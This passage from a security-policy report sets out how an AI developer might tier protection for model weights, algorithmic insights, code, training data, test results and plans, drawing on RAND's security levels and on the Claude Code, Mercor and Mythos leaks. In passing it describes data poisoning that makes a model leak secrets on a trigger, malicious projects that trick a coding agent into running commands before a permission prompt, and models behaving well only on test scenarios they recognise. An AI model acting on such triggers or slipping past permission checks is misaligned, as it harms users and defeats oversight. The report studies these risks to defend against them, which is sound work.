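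The amount of data needed can be small. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to turn ordinary small models into reasoning models. RAND put the cost of generating 750 words with GPT-4 at no more than half a cent. At that rate, 800,000 answers of 7,500 words each would cost about $40,000 to generate. A customer would pay more than the cost of generation, and newer models may be more expensive, but even a hundred times as much, $4 million, is far less than the cost of a large training run.

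Distillation can also save most of the computation needed to train the student. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. DistilBERT was a small model copying another fairly small one, so these figures should not be applied directly to frontier models. Distillation alone also cannot be expected to make the student better than its teacher.

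How much to discount the value of a theft therefore depends on the asset. A rival may be able to copy most of a released model's commercially useful abilities by distilling it through the product. Stealing the weights adds the remaining quality, the abilities that safeguards block, and the model's internal design. Distillation is no substitute for stealing an unreleased model, because the rival cannot query it. It is a partial substitute for stealing a training recipe, since the rival gets some of the results without learning how the developer achieved them.

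A developer can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting queries and closing suspicious accounts. If these measures work, a rival has more reason to steal the weights, so the developer should review the weights' tier when it introduces the measures.

A developer that assumes very fast progress in methods and then also subtracts a large amount for distillation may be counting the same effect twice. Epoch AI explains that analysts measuring efficiency usually count the computation used to train the student model but not the teacher, so distilled models look like progress in methods, though some studies try to exclude them.

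### Which inputs are guesses

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what a rival would gain by stealing the weights of a released model 16 months after training. The final training run cost $1 billion, and the developer recorded another $1.5 billion of spending on experiments. The developer calculates the gain three times, with inputs chosen to give a low, middle and high value.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
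|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Known |
| Experiments a rival would have to repeat | None | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Guess, with a known maximum |
| Efficiency gain in 16 months | 21.5× | 4× | 2.5× | Disputed estimates |
| Replacement compute | $47 million | $375 million | $1 billion | Calculated |
| Share the thief could use | 25% | 50% | 100% | Guess |
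| Share with no cheap substitute | 20% | 50% | 90% | Guess |
| Value to the rival | $2 million | $94 million | $900 million | Calculated |

The highest estimate is almost 400 times the lowest. The efficiency gain changes the result by a factor of more than eight, each of the two discounts by about four, and the experiments by 2.5. The real uncertainty is smaller, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and the low column probably counts distillation twice. Tadepalli also found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other input to a model of AI-driven research.

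Estimating lead time takes fewer inputs, but the main one is less certain. A developer knows roughly how quickly its own techniques go out of date, but it can only guess how long a rival would need to find one, because it cannot see the rival's unpublished work. Whether rediscovery would take one year or three makes no difference if the technique will be obsolete in six months, but it determines the lead time if the technique will last for three years. In that case, the developer should ask researchers who have recently worked elsewhere for their general impression, without asking for a former employer's secrets.

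Such rough numbers can still help identify the likely attackers. RAND's OC3 category covers operations costing up to $1 million, OC4 up to $10 million and OC5 up to $1 billion. Even at the low figure of $2 million, a successful OC3 operation would pay for itself. An OC4 operation would pay for itself at the middle and high figures, while an OC5 operation costing the full $1 billion would not at any of them. A government may have motives other than money, and one break-in can yield several assets, so this comparison gives only the minimum attacker capability the developer should plan for. In this case, the developer needs better estimates only if they could bring the value below $10 million.

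## Placing source code and algorithmic insights

A developer that knows roughly what a theft would be worth to a rival still has to decide whether to put its algorithmic insights in a higher tier than its model weights, the same tier or a lower one. That decision also affects source code, because much of the most sensitive code is sensitive for the insights it contains.

### Above, beside or below the weights

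In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that developers had to protect algorithmic secrets immediately and weights increasingly as models became more powerful. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. But researchers were already working out the methods that much stronger models would use, and a rival that stole them in 2024 would still have them when those models arrived. He therefore wanted the strictest security for secrets years before weights needed it, but he thought work on weight security also had to start right away because it would take years.

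Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, since successful espionage rarely becomes public and a rival may have discovered a technique independently.

Aschenbrenner did not expect algorithmic secrets to matter more than weights forever. He most feared the theft of a future model that could do AI research, because the thief could use it immediately to catch up from far behind. If AI caused much of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, such models are beginning to exist. By his argument, the best weights would then need at least as much protection as the secrets.

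In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much. Anyone can remember a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Secrets are also useful only to someone with the hardware to train or run models, so Brundage thought that what matters in the end is who has the most capable weights. He compared weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people depend on those keys, but hardly anyone needs to hold one, and companies routinely keep them safe.

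Brundage was also worried about slowing research. If a company divides up its information, fewer people look at each problem. A company could not accept a measure that halved its pace or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring government clearances for everyone would exclude the many non-citizens American AI companies depend on.

Aschenbrenner had already answered some of these objections. He thought that only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea, and that the company could vet and monitor those dozens closely. He cited quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though, he had heard, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because trading firms often use non-compete agreements to keep departing staff away from rivals,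 and California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce such agreements.

He also described the slowdown in research as a collective problem. A company that slows its research by 10 per cent falls behind its domestic competitors, but if all of them accept the same slowdown, their relative positions don't change and the country keeps its lead. This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't help a company that has to set its tiers before those rules exist.

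For that company, the progress lost to secrecy depends on how much of its research the secrecy slows. Suppose a technique gives it a three-month lead, and strict protection cuts the chance of theft this year from 40 to 10 per cent. The protection then saves an expected 0.9 months of lead. If it slows all the company's research by 10 per cent, the company loses 1.2 months of progress over the year, so the protection is not worthwhile. If it slows only a fifth of the research by that much, the company loses about a quarter of a month, and the protection is clearly worthwhile.

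Strict tiers therefore make sense for a short list of secrets that few people need and that competitors are unlikely to find soon. Brundage might well accept such a list, since he agreed that some secrets are probably worth protecting for a while. He was mainly asking which security effort the whole industry should invest in, not how each company should rank its assets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say whether weights or algorithmic insights should rank higher. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A thief who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have gained no model, but could have made each of their later models much more useful.

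Most insights are useful only to someone who can afford to train models, but cheap techniques are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods to strengthen open-weight models, which anyone can download. For public safety, a developer's most dangerous insight may therefore be a cheap way to draw weapons knowledge out of such a model. That insight belongs in the same tier as the most dangerous weights, even if no competitor would pay for it.

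### How RAND studied the theft of insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a study in July 2026 that drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. They asked the experts which attacks each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work, then compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

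The result is a catalogue of 44 attack routes. RAND took 38 of them from its report on weights and added six:

- former employees who share what they know
- elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret through apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger

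Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they work well for a secret short enough to write on a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to capture sensitive information by sight alone. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

The experts considered human sources the most serious threat and rated attacks through them highly feasible for every class of attacker. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, trick current ones or find exposed passwords, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

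Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer, and RAND converted the totals into ratings on a five-point scale. A high rating therefore shows that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was easy. RAND says the full scores are in an appendix, but that appendix doesn't contain them.

The panel was also weighted towards security. RAND lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. Such a panel is better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much the defences would slow researchers down.

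The experts agreed about basic precautions, the threat from insiders and the need to divide up sensitive information. They disagreed about physical security, largely according to their backgrounds. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. The other main dispute was over whether particular secrets were worth the burden of strict security.

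### What changes from ISL1 to ISL5

RAND used these judgements to define its five insight security levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer adds | What it costs researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keeps test models off the public internet; runs software that detects intruders | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Shares sensitive research only with teams that need it; manages every phone and laptop that reaches it; trains staff and follows a set procedure when they leave | Asking before they read another team's work; using only approved browser extensions; keeping secrets out of personal messaging apps |
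| ISL3 | Labels secrets formally and uses software to keep them apart; screens new staff; watches for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives for research; limits on screenshots and copying; clear desks and spot checks |
| ISL4 | Cuts the most sensitive work off from the internet; requires two people to open the most sensitive secrets; encrypts each group of secrets separately | No personal phones in secure areas; searches on the way out; approval for foreign travel; reporting relationships that could expose them to pressure |
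| ISL5 | Moves the work into isolated, shielded buildings; requires government clearance or similar vetting; bars staff from working on more than one of the most sensitive groups of secrets | No remote work; no talking about the secrets outside approved areas; travel restrictions; possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL1 and ISL2 ordinary good practice that many developers may already follow. ISL3 is a noticeable burden, but defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already work this way. From ISL4 on, the rules affect employees' private lives, and the company has to plan years ahead for suitable buildings and staff vetting. ISL5 is particularly awkward for AI research because it largely prevents people from combining techniques from several areas, which is how good ideas often arise.

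Some rules are less of a burden for frontier developers than for other companies. Under ISL4, staff who work on sensitive insights may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. This would be a serious loss for most software companies in 2026, but a frontier developer can run its own model inside the secure network instead. It still has to limit which secrets the assistant can read.

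ISL1, the lowest level, is supposed to stop amateurs, but nearly all the measures it adds are technical, apart from confidentiality agreements. These measures do little to stop an amateur who questions a friendly researcher at a party, which is the kind of attack that worried the experts most. Staff training starts only at ISL2, and a full programme against insider threats only at ISL3. A developer with any insight worth stealing should therefore start at ISL2, even if it expects only unskilled attackers.

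Each level for algorithmic insights also includes the controls from the matching level for weights. Many of those controls, such as encryption and strong authentication, protect both kinds of asset. Weights can also reveal an unpublished architecture, so a developer that wants to keep an architecture secret must also protect the models that use it.

RAND's scale lets a developer protect insights at a lower level than weights, but not at a higher level than the weights of the models that use them. A developer that wants ISL4 for a new architecture therefore needs level 4 controls for any model that uses it. Even if Aschenbrenner was right that secrets were more urgent in 2024, a developer following RAND's scale would have had to improve the security of both secrets and weights.

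### Four kinds of source code

Code that contains an algorithmic insight belongs in the same tier as the insight. But protecting the whole codebase at the tier of its most valuable secret would prevent most engineers from working. A reasonable starting point is to split the code into four kinds and use RAND's security levels as the tiers.

| Kind of code | Suggested tier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
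| Training code that contains insights | ISL4 for the short list of top secrets, ISL3 for the rest | A rival could use it to improve many future models |
| Serving code | ISL3, but the same tier as the weights for code that loads or decrypts them | It saves a large operator money and could help a thief reach the weights |
| Agent software | ISL3 before release, ISL2 afterwards | Rivals can observe it and build their own |
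| Ordinary product code | ISL2, without limits on which engineers can read it | It reveals little about how to build AI |

Training code gets the highest tier because it records exact settings that a researcher might not remember. Much of the code around those settings is routine, such as job scheduling and error logging. The developer should keep the sensitive files separate so that most engineers never need access to them. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that assembles the sensitive parts only while a particular job runs, then removes the assembled version or restricts access to it. A thief who breaks in at any other time may find only fragments.

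Serving code runs a finished model for its users. It contains techniques for handling many requests together, managing memory, and having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. All these techniques have published versions, so the secret is usually an improvement on them. Like other techniques that make models cheaper to serve, such an improvement is valuable mainly to competitors, so ISL3 is probably enough. The small part of the code that handles the weights' decryption keys belongs in the same tier as the keys.

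Agent software, often called a harness, lets a model take actions as well as answer questions. It gives the model tools, controls what information the model sees, and requires the user's approval before risky actions. It can improve a model's performance considerably, so it has commercial value. But customers can watch it work, and it is often installed on their computers, where skilled programmers can study it. Strict secrecy therefore makes the most sense before release.

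An important exception is agent software that a developer builds to test how much damage a model could do. A harness that makes models much better at hacking could also work with open-weight models, and a thief would not need a large data centre to use it. Developers should protect such a harness at the same tier as a dangerous model and never keep it in the same repository as the commercial product.

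Ordinary product code includes websites, billing systems and mobile apps. Attackers may search it for flaws, so it needs competent security. However, making engineers request access to each part would slow their work and protect little that a rival wants.

### Testing the split on the Claude Code leak

Anthropic's accidental publication of Claude Code's source code is a useful test case because it exposed almost all of a successful agent harness. Anthropic distributes the product through npm, a public service for sharing software, and normally scrambles the code first. At the end of March 2026, it included a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the original code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed the package.

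The leak did not include model weights. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

Rivals could study some clever engineering in Claude Code's leaked source. According to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026), the agent keeps a short index of where it has stored information and loads the details only when it needs them. It updates the index only after successfully saving a file, so failed attempts do not clutter its memory. It also treats its memory as a hint to check against the user's actual code. VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and estimated Claude Code's annual revenue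 at $2.5 billion. That revenue also depends on the model, the brand and the sales force, so it is a poor measure of what the leaked code was worth.

Later evidence suggests that the code was useful but replaceable. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including a circulated copy of Claude Code, and finds that all eleven are built from the same seven basic parts. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code but scored in the same range as systems a thousand times larger on a standard test of software repairs. The comparison is loose because the agents ran different models, but it suggests that much of the extra code in commercial products goes into safety, error recovery and cost control, and that a rival could get a model to complete tasks without it.

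Barbaste and colleagues also describe a project that started with a very simple agent and automatically improved its tools, memory and other components. The improved agent scored 71.9 per cent on the same test, and the improvements carried over to other families of models. This shows that agent software matters a good deal, and that a rival may be able to rediscover good designs without much human work.

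Competitors did copy Claude Code after the leak. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact vocabulary for hooks, which let users run their own commands at set points, and added a tool for importing Claude Code settings and sessions. Another agent, OpenHands, added support for Claude Code's plugin format. But Anthropic had to make these formats public because customers write hooks and plugins themselves, so the copying shows that rivals wanted Claude Code's customers, not that they needed its source code.

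Some of Anthropic's competitors publish their agent software deliberately. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Qwen Code, an agent for Alibaba's Qwen models, began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI and now has the most comprehensive hook system of the five agents compared. OpenAI also publishes parts of its harness. In *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026), eWeek infers that OpenAI expects its advantage to come from its models and distribution, while Anthropic regarded the harness as one of its crown jewels. The inference about Anthropic is weak, because companies keep most of their code private by default. Overall, the evidence supports ISL2 for released agent software.

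Attackers had more reason than competitors to read one part of the code. VentureBeat warned that attackers could use it to design malicious projects that trick Claude Code into running commands before the user sees a permission request. That could harm customers, but moving the code to a higher tier would do little to protect them, because every customer already has a scrambled copy. The developer should instead design permission checks that still work after attackers have read them.

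The most damaging material may have been information that the code didn't need to contain. Comments in the code mentioned unreleased models and gave one version's rate of false claims as 29 to 30 per cent, up from 16.7 per cent in an earlier one. The code also described Kairos, an unreleased feature that would let the agent keep working in the background. A security researcher told Nolan that the code could reveal internal interfaces and processes, which might help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models.

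Sorting code into the four kinds would not have caught this material, because test results and product plans can appear in any of them. A developer therefore has to search agent and product code for such details before giving it a low tier, and again before each release. It should also use software to check every package for debugging files, since one packaging mistake can publish code in any tier.

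## Placing datasets, evaluation results and strategic plans

RAND's scales for weights and insights do not cover datasets, evaluation results or strategic plans. A developer can place these by asking the same four questions about each item. Whom would a leak hurt? How hard would it be for a rival to produce an equivalent, or for the developer to replace the item after a leak? What would a rival gain? How quickly does the item go out of date? The answers vary so much within each class that a single tier for "data" or "plans" would be wrong for most of the items in it.

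RAND's attacker classes still work as tiers for datasets, evaluation results and strategic plans, though any level chosen this way is only a starting point. A level 3 asset, for example, should be protected against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The security team can borrow controls for documents from the insight security levels, and controls for files of many terabytes from the levels for weights.

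### Five kinds of data

| Data | Whom a leak would hurt | How else a rival could get it | How fast it ages | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped public text | Hardly anyone | Scrape the same pages | Slowly | 1 |
| Licensed data | The owner, and the developer if it broke the contract | Buy a licence, unless the first one is exclusive | News quickly, books slowly | 2, or whatever the contract requires |
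| Expert-written examples | The developer | Hire similar experts | In a year or two, as models outgrow them | 2 |
| User data | The users | No lawful way | Very slowly | 3 |
| Hazardous technical data | The public | Hire rare specialists | Very slowly | The same as the most dangerous weights |

The Level 1 rating for scraped text reflects only how secret it must be kept. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating outside data until software and human reviewers have checked it for planted attacks, because poisoned text can corrupt a model trained on it. A developer may therefore let most staff read the text but very few change it.

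The recipe for filtering scraped text can be worth far more than the text itself. It includes the rules for removing duplicates and junk, the proportions of code, textbooks and conversation, and a record of the mixtures that failed. If good filtering cuts the computation for a $1 billion training run by a third, a rival who steals the recipe saves about $333 million and can reuse the recipe on pages scraped next year. The rival could scrape the raw text for a tiny fraction of that amount. The recipe is an algorithmic insight, so it belongs at ISL3, or at ISL4 if it is on the developer's short list of top secrets.

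Filtered text needs more protection than the raw text because a thief can compare the two and train a small model to imitate the filter. A sample is enough for this, and a million pages at 5 kilobytes each come to only 5 gigabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the building gives little protection. Filtered text should start in the same tier as the recipe.

Expert-written examples are similar. If 20,000 of them cost $200 each, a rival needs $4 million and a few months to commission its own set, possibly from the same supplier. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, a large US supplier of such data, plans to open an office in Asia and seek clients there, including Chinese model developers. But the rival would not know what the first developer had asked the experts to write or how it had graded their work. The instructions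 and grading criteria reveal which skills the developer is training and how, so they belong in the same tier as the filtering recipe, above the examples.

User data needs protection mainly for the users' sake. A leaked conversation about an illness or a divorce can't be taken back, and it may still hurt the person decades later. Some conversations, such as those of officials or dissidents, need level 4 because intelligence agencies may want to read them. Outside reviewers create further copies, which need the same level as the original. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at other companies review millions of conversations without consent. Developers can often spend less by deleting conversations early than by guarding them.

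Hazardous technical data, such as material collected to test or train a model on dangerous biology, is the most sensitive of the five. It takes up little space, it goes out of date slowly, and a thief can use it with an open-weight model. Developers sometimes create such a collection by accident when they filter dangerous documents out of training text and store the rejected documents together. They should delete these documents or protect them as hazardous data.

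### The Mercor breach

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In late March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP breached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group tampered with a security scanner to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, then published two malicious versions of the tool. These were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and keys from computers that installed them. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

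Another group, Lapsus$, later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Mercor's customers had more reason to worry about a much smaller asset, their methods for selecting and labeling training data. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Those are likely places to find a customer's instructions, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any training methods leaked.

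Mercor (2026) reported in June that the breach had a "very limited" impact on customer information because many customers work on their own platforms, and that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Meta, however, said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review (teiss, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor had an interest in playing down the breach, but its explanation is plausible, so a useful precaution is for a developer to keep its instructions and finished examples on its own systems and have the supplier's experts log in there.

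The people whose records were in Mercor's files had no such protection. The Next Web put the number possibly affected at more than 40,000, while Mercor spoke of a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. Both can be right, since 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million. At least seven lawsuits followed, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* says they allege the exposure of interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Such screenshots may also show a client's confidential tasks, so a supplier that treats them as routine monitoring data will protect them too lightly.

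Suppliers that serve several rivals can also attract stronger attackers than any one client would. If four clients each had secrets at the supplier worth $3 million to a thief, the combined $12 million would repay an OC4 operation costing $10 million, although no single client's secrets would. Developers also can't count on the market to make suppliers careful. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. The developer therefore has to write the tier's requirements into the contract and check that the supplier meets them.

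### Test questions, scores and transcripts

Hidden test questions stop being useful once a later model has trained on them. If a model would score 40 per cent on a 200-question test without having seen any of the questions, memorising the answers to 50 leaked ones would raise its score to 55 per cent, because it would get those 50 right plus 60 of the other 150.

When a test of dangerous abilities leaks into training data, the model can look more dangerous than it is, which is wasteful but fairly safe. A leaked test of behaviour can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may recognise the scenario from training and behave well only there. The developer might then relax its safeguards based on a result that doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere.

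Level 3 is reasonable for hidden test questions while they are in use. The developer can replace them, but it would have to pay experts again and could no longer compare new models with old ones. It should also keep a second set that never leaves its own machines, because testing another company's closed model means sending the questions to that company's servers. The developer can publish the questions once models answer nearly all of them correctly.

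Most evaluation scores can be public. Customers want them, and outsiders need some of them to judge how dangerous a model is. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The risk that a poor score will embarrass the company is not a good reason to put it in a high tier. Scores may need level 2 or 3 for a few weeks before a release, because they are part of the release plan.

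The detailed records behind the scores are much more sensitive than the scores. If testers get a model to give correct and dangerous technical answers, the transcript can help someone who has no access to the model. It therefore needs at least the same tier as the model that produced it, and moving the model to a lower tier later doesn't justify moving the transcript. The testers' answer key needs the same protection, as do their comments on wrong answers, since an expert's correction may be more useful to an attacker than anything the model wrote.

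A record of how to bypass a safeguard may be useless once the developer fixes the weakness, but the same method may still work on older versions or on other companies' models. The developer should start the record at level 4 and move it down only after fixing the weakness and checking those other models too. Automated tests can produce thousands of transcripts overnight, too many to label one by one, so the testing software should save them to a restricted store from the start. Someone can then write a summary for wider use that leaves out the prompts and answers.

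### Plans and the Mythos exposure

A developer can sometimes change a leaked plan, though it cannot replace the plan the way it can replace a dataset. It can move a release date in an afternoon, but a contract for electricity or chips may bind it for years.

Release dates are worth money even to people with no interest in building AI. In December 2025, a few accounts bet on Polymarket that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has shown that those bettors had inside knowledge, but OpenAI reportedly dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The person most likely to steal a release date may therefore be an employee,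 whom level 2 controls are not built to stop. Even so, level 2 with a ban on betting makes more sense than compartments, because engineers, marketing staff and outside partners all need to know the date, and it no longer needs protecting after the launch.

Details of compute purchases deserve level 3 because they stay useful for longer. A rival that knows what a developer pays and when its orders will arrive can bargain better with the same suppliers and estimate the size of the developer's next training run. The locations of future data centres would also interest a foreign government.

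Knowledge of an unreleased capability can matter too, as Anthropic found in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a public, searchable store. Its blog software made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting. Many were unused images and logos, but one described a private retreat for European chief executives.

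Another was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. It revealed that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it was the company's most powerful yet and expensive to run, and that Anthropic considered it far ahead of any other in hacking ability. It also set out a plan to release the model early to organisations so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

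Judged by the four questions, the draft was not very sensitive. It contained no weights and, as far as Nolan's account shows, no training methods, so a rival learned roughly what Anthropic had achieved but not how. Much of it would soon have been public anyway. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of the model in April. The early warning may have helped some defenders.

The leak's most serious effect was probably on the security of the weights. Any thief who read the news learned that Anthropic had a finished, unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability. A developer in that position should watch the weights more closely after a leak. Level 3 is appropriate for unreleased capabilities of this kind until they are announced. The retreat document needed protection for a different reason, the guests' safety and privacy, which no longer applied once they went home.

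The exposure happened because staff put the files in the wrong place, so a stricter label would not have prevented it. The rules for plans should name the systems where staff may keep them and exclude any system that publishes by default. Documents that combine information, such as a draft announcement with test results, prices and dates, can also need a higher tier than their parts.

### Inside information at a listed developer

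When a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, some of its results and plans become inside information, which US law calls material nonpublic information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For something that may or may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. If a failed safety test creates a 20 per cent chance of a delay that would cut the company's value by 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2 per cent, or $20 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. Investors would want to know about an expected loss of that size, although the law sets no fixed percentage.

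Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), a person generally trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they buy or sell, even if it isn't why they traded. This now applies to Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and listed in November. Its researchers often know before anyone else how good its next model is.

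At most companies, a fairly small group has material nonpublic information, but at an AI developer, anyone who can read the internal test results may have it. For example, if one of Anthropic's unredacted risk reports contains something material, none of the 200 or more employees who receive it could safely trade until that information becomes public.

One solution is a preset trading plan, under which an employee fixes the dates, amounts and prices of stock sales in advance. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring such plans for all staff, though they are typically only for top executives and some finance and legal employees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. No decision was known at the time. With these plans, a company could keep safety results in a tier open to its researchers without freezing their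 trading after every test.

Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, limits whom the company itself may tell. eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires a company that gives material nonpublic information to brokers, investment managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it to tell the public too, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. The rule does not cover people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, or who expressly agree to keep the information secret. The SEC also narrowed the rule so that it would not interfere with disclosures to the media or communications with government agencies.

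If Anthropic had been publicly traded in March, a journalist's discovery of the Mythos draft would probably not have broken Regulation FD. But a senior executive who emailed the draft to a fund manager would have had to publish it, unless the manager had agreed to keep it confidential.

Listing on a stock exchange also requires a developer to disclose some of its plans. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A developer can hardly keep such facts in a high tier after filing them with a regulator, but it can still protect the unpublished prices and technical details.

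"Inside information" should be a label separate from the protection tier. A test score may be harmless and have little commercial value after the launch, but trading on it before then may still be illegal. The label should name the event after which it no longer applies, usually a public announcement. A record of a model's dangerous answers may also carry the label, but it must stay in its high tier after the label is removed.

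### A low default tier for safety findings

Anyone who wants to share one of a developer's secrets should, in most cases, have to justify sharing it. There is a good case for reversing this rule for safety findings, such as evidence that a training method makes models deceptive or a better way to detect misuse. These findings would start at level 1, and anyone who wanted a higher level would have to give a reason.

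Sharing such findings usually does the company little harm and makes the public safer, and outsiders may find errors in the work. The default label matters because few people ask to have it lowered. A researcher who needs three approvals to publish a minor result will often move on to the next project instead.

Even so, someone else should read a low-tier finding before the author publishes it, to make sure that it contains no working attack, dangerous technical answers or hidden test questions. Usually the author can remove these and share the rest. If the sensitive details are themselves the finding, as with a precise account of what a monitoring system fails to detect, the developer should give it a high tier and share it only with those who can fix the problem.

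A developer that finds a weakness affecting other companies' models should delay publishing it. The developer can tell those companies privately and set a date for publication, as security researchers do with software flaws, often after about 90 days. Without a date, the delay tends to become permanent.

Safety research that also makes models more capable is harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, came partly from work on getting AI systems to do what people want. A low default tier for everything labelled "safety" would let such techniques out and tempt researchers who like to publish to use the label too broadly. The reviewer should therefore consider how much a technique improves a model's abilities, whatever its purpose. If it improves them a lot, it should go through the same assessment as any other algorithmic insight.

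Securities law adds a smaller complication when a listed developer wants to share an important finding with a business partner that also owns its shares. Anthropic says the holders of one class of its stock are primarily strategic business partners, so this could easily happen. A confidentiality agreement satisfies Regulation FD but stops the partner from passing the finding on. If the finding is safe to publish, releasing it to everyone at once avoids the problem and reaches more people who could use it.

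## When harmless pieces add up to a secret

A developer can correctly judge the sensitivity of each document, dataset and test result on its own and still lose a secret, because a thief can work it out by combining several items that each reveal little. This is called aggregation, or the mosaic effect. Sorting files into tiers by their individual contents will miss this risk, because no single file contains the secret.

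### Compilations and mosaics

Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets US federal agencies classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The order still governed declassification reviews in July 2026, according to ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026).

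Both conditions would be useful in a company. Under the first, a large collection of documents is sensitive only if someone identifies what the documents reveal together. The order's general standards also require an official who can describe the damage that disclosure would do. Under the second, if one memo reveals the secret by itself, the memo is in the wrong tier, and the company should move it instead of restricting the whole folder. Under a federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, a compilation consists of items that already existed. An analyst's report that draws a new conclusion from them is more than a compilation, so it needs its own assessment.

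Intelligence agencies call this idea the mosaic theory, and they use it both to collect information and to withhold it. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported that US intelligence officials opened a centre in 2005 to gather freely available material, from foreign news reports to slogans on T-shirts. A rival could similarly gather a developer's job adverts and conference talks, then combine them with whatever it manages to steal.

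### A recipe with 1,024 possible versions

Suppose a training recipe has five important settings, and a competent rival can narrow each one down to four plausible values. That leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 possible recipes. If each trial costs $1 million, trying them all costs about $1 billion.

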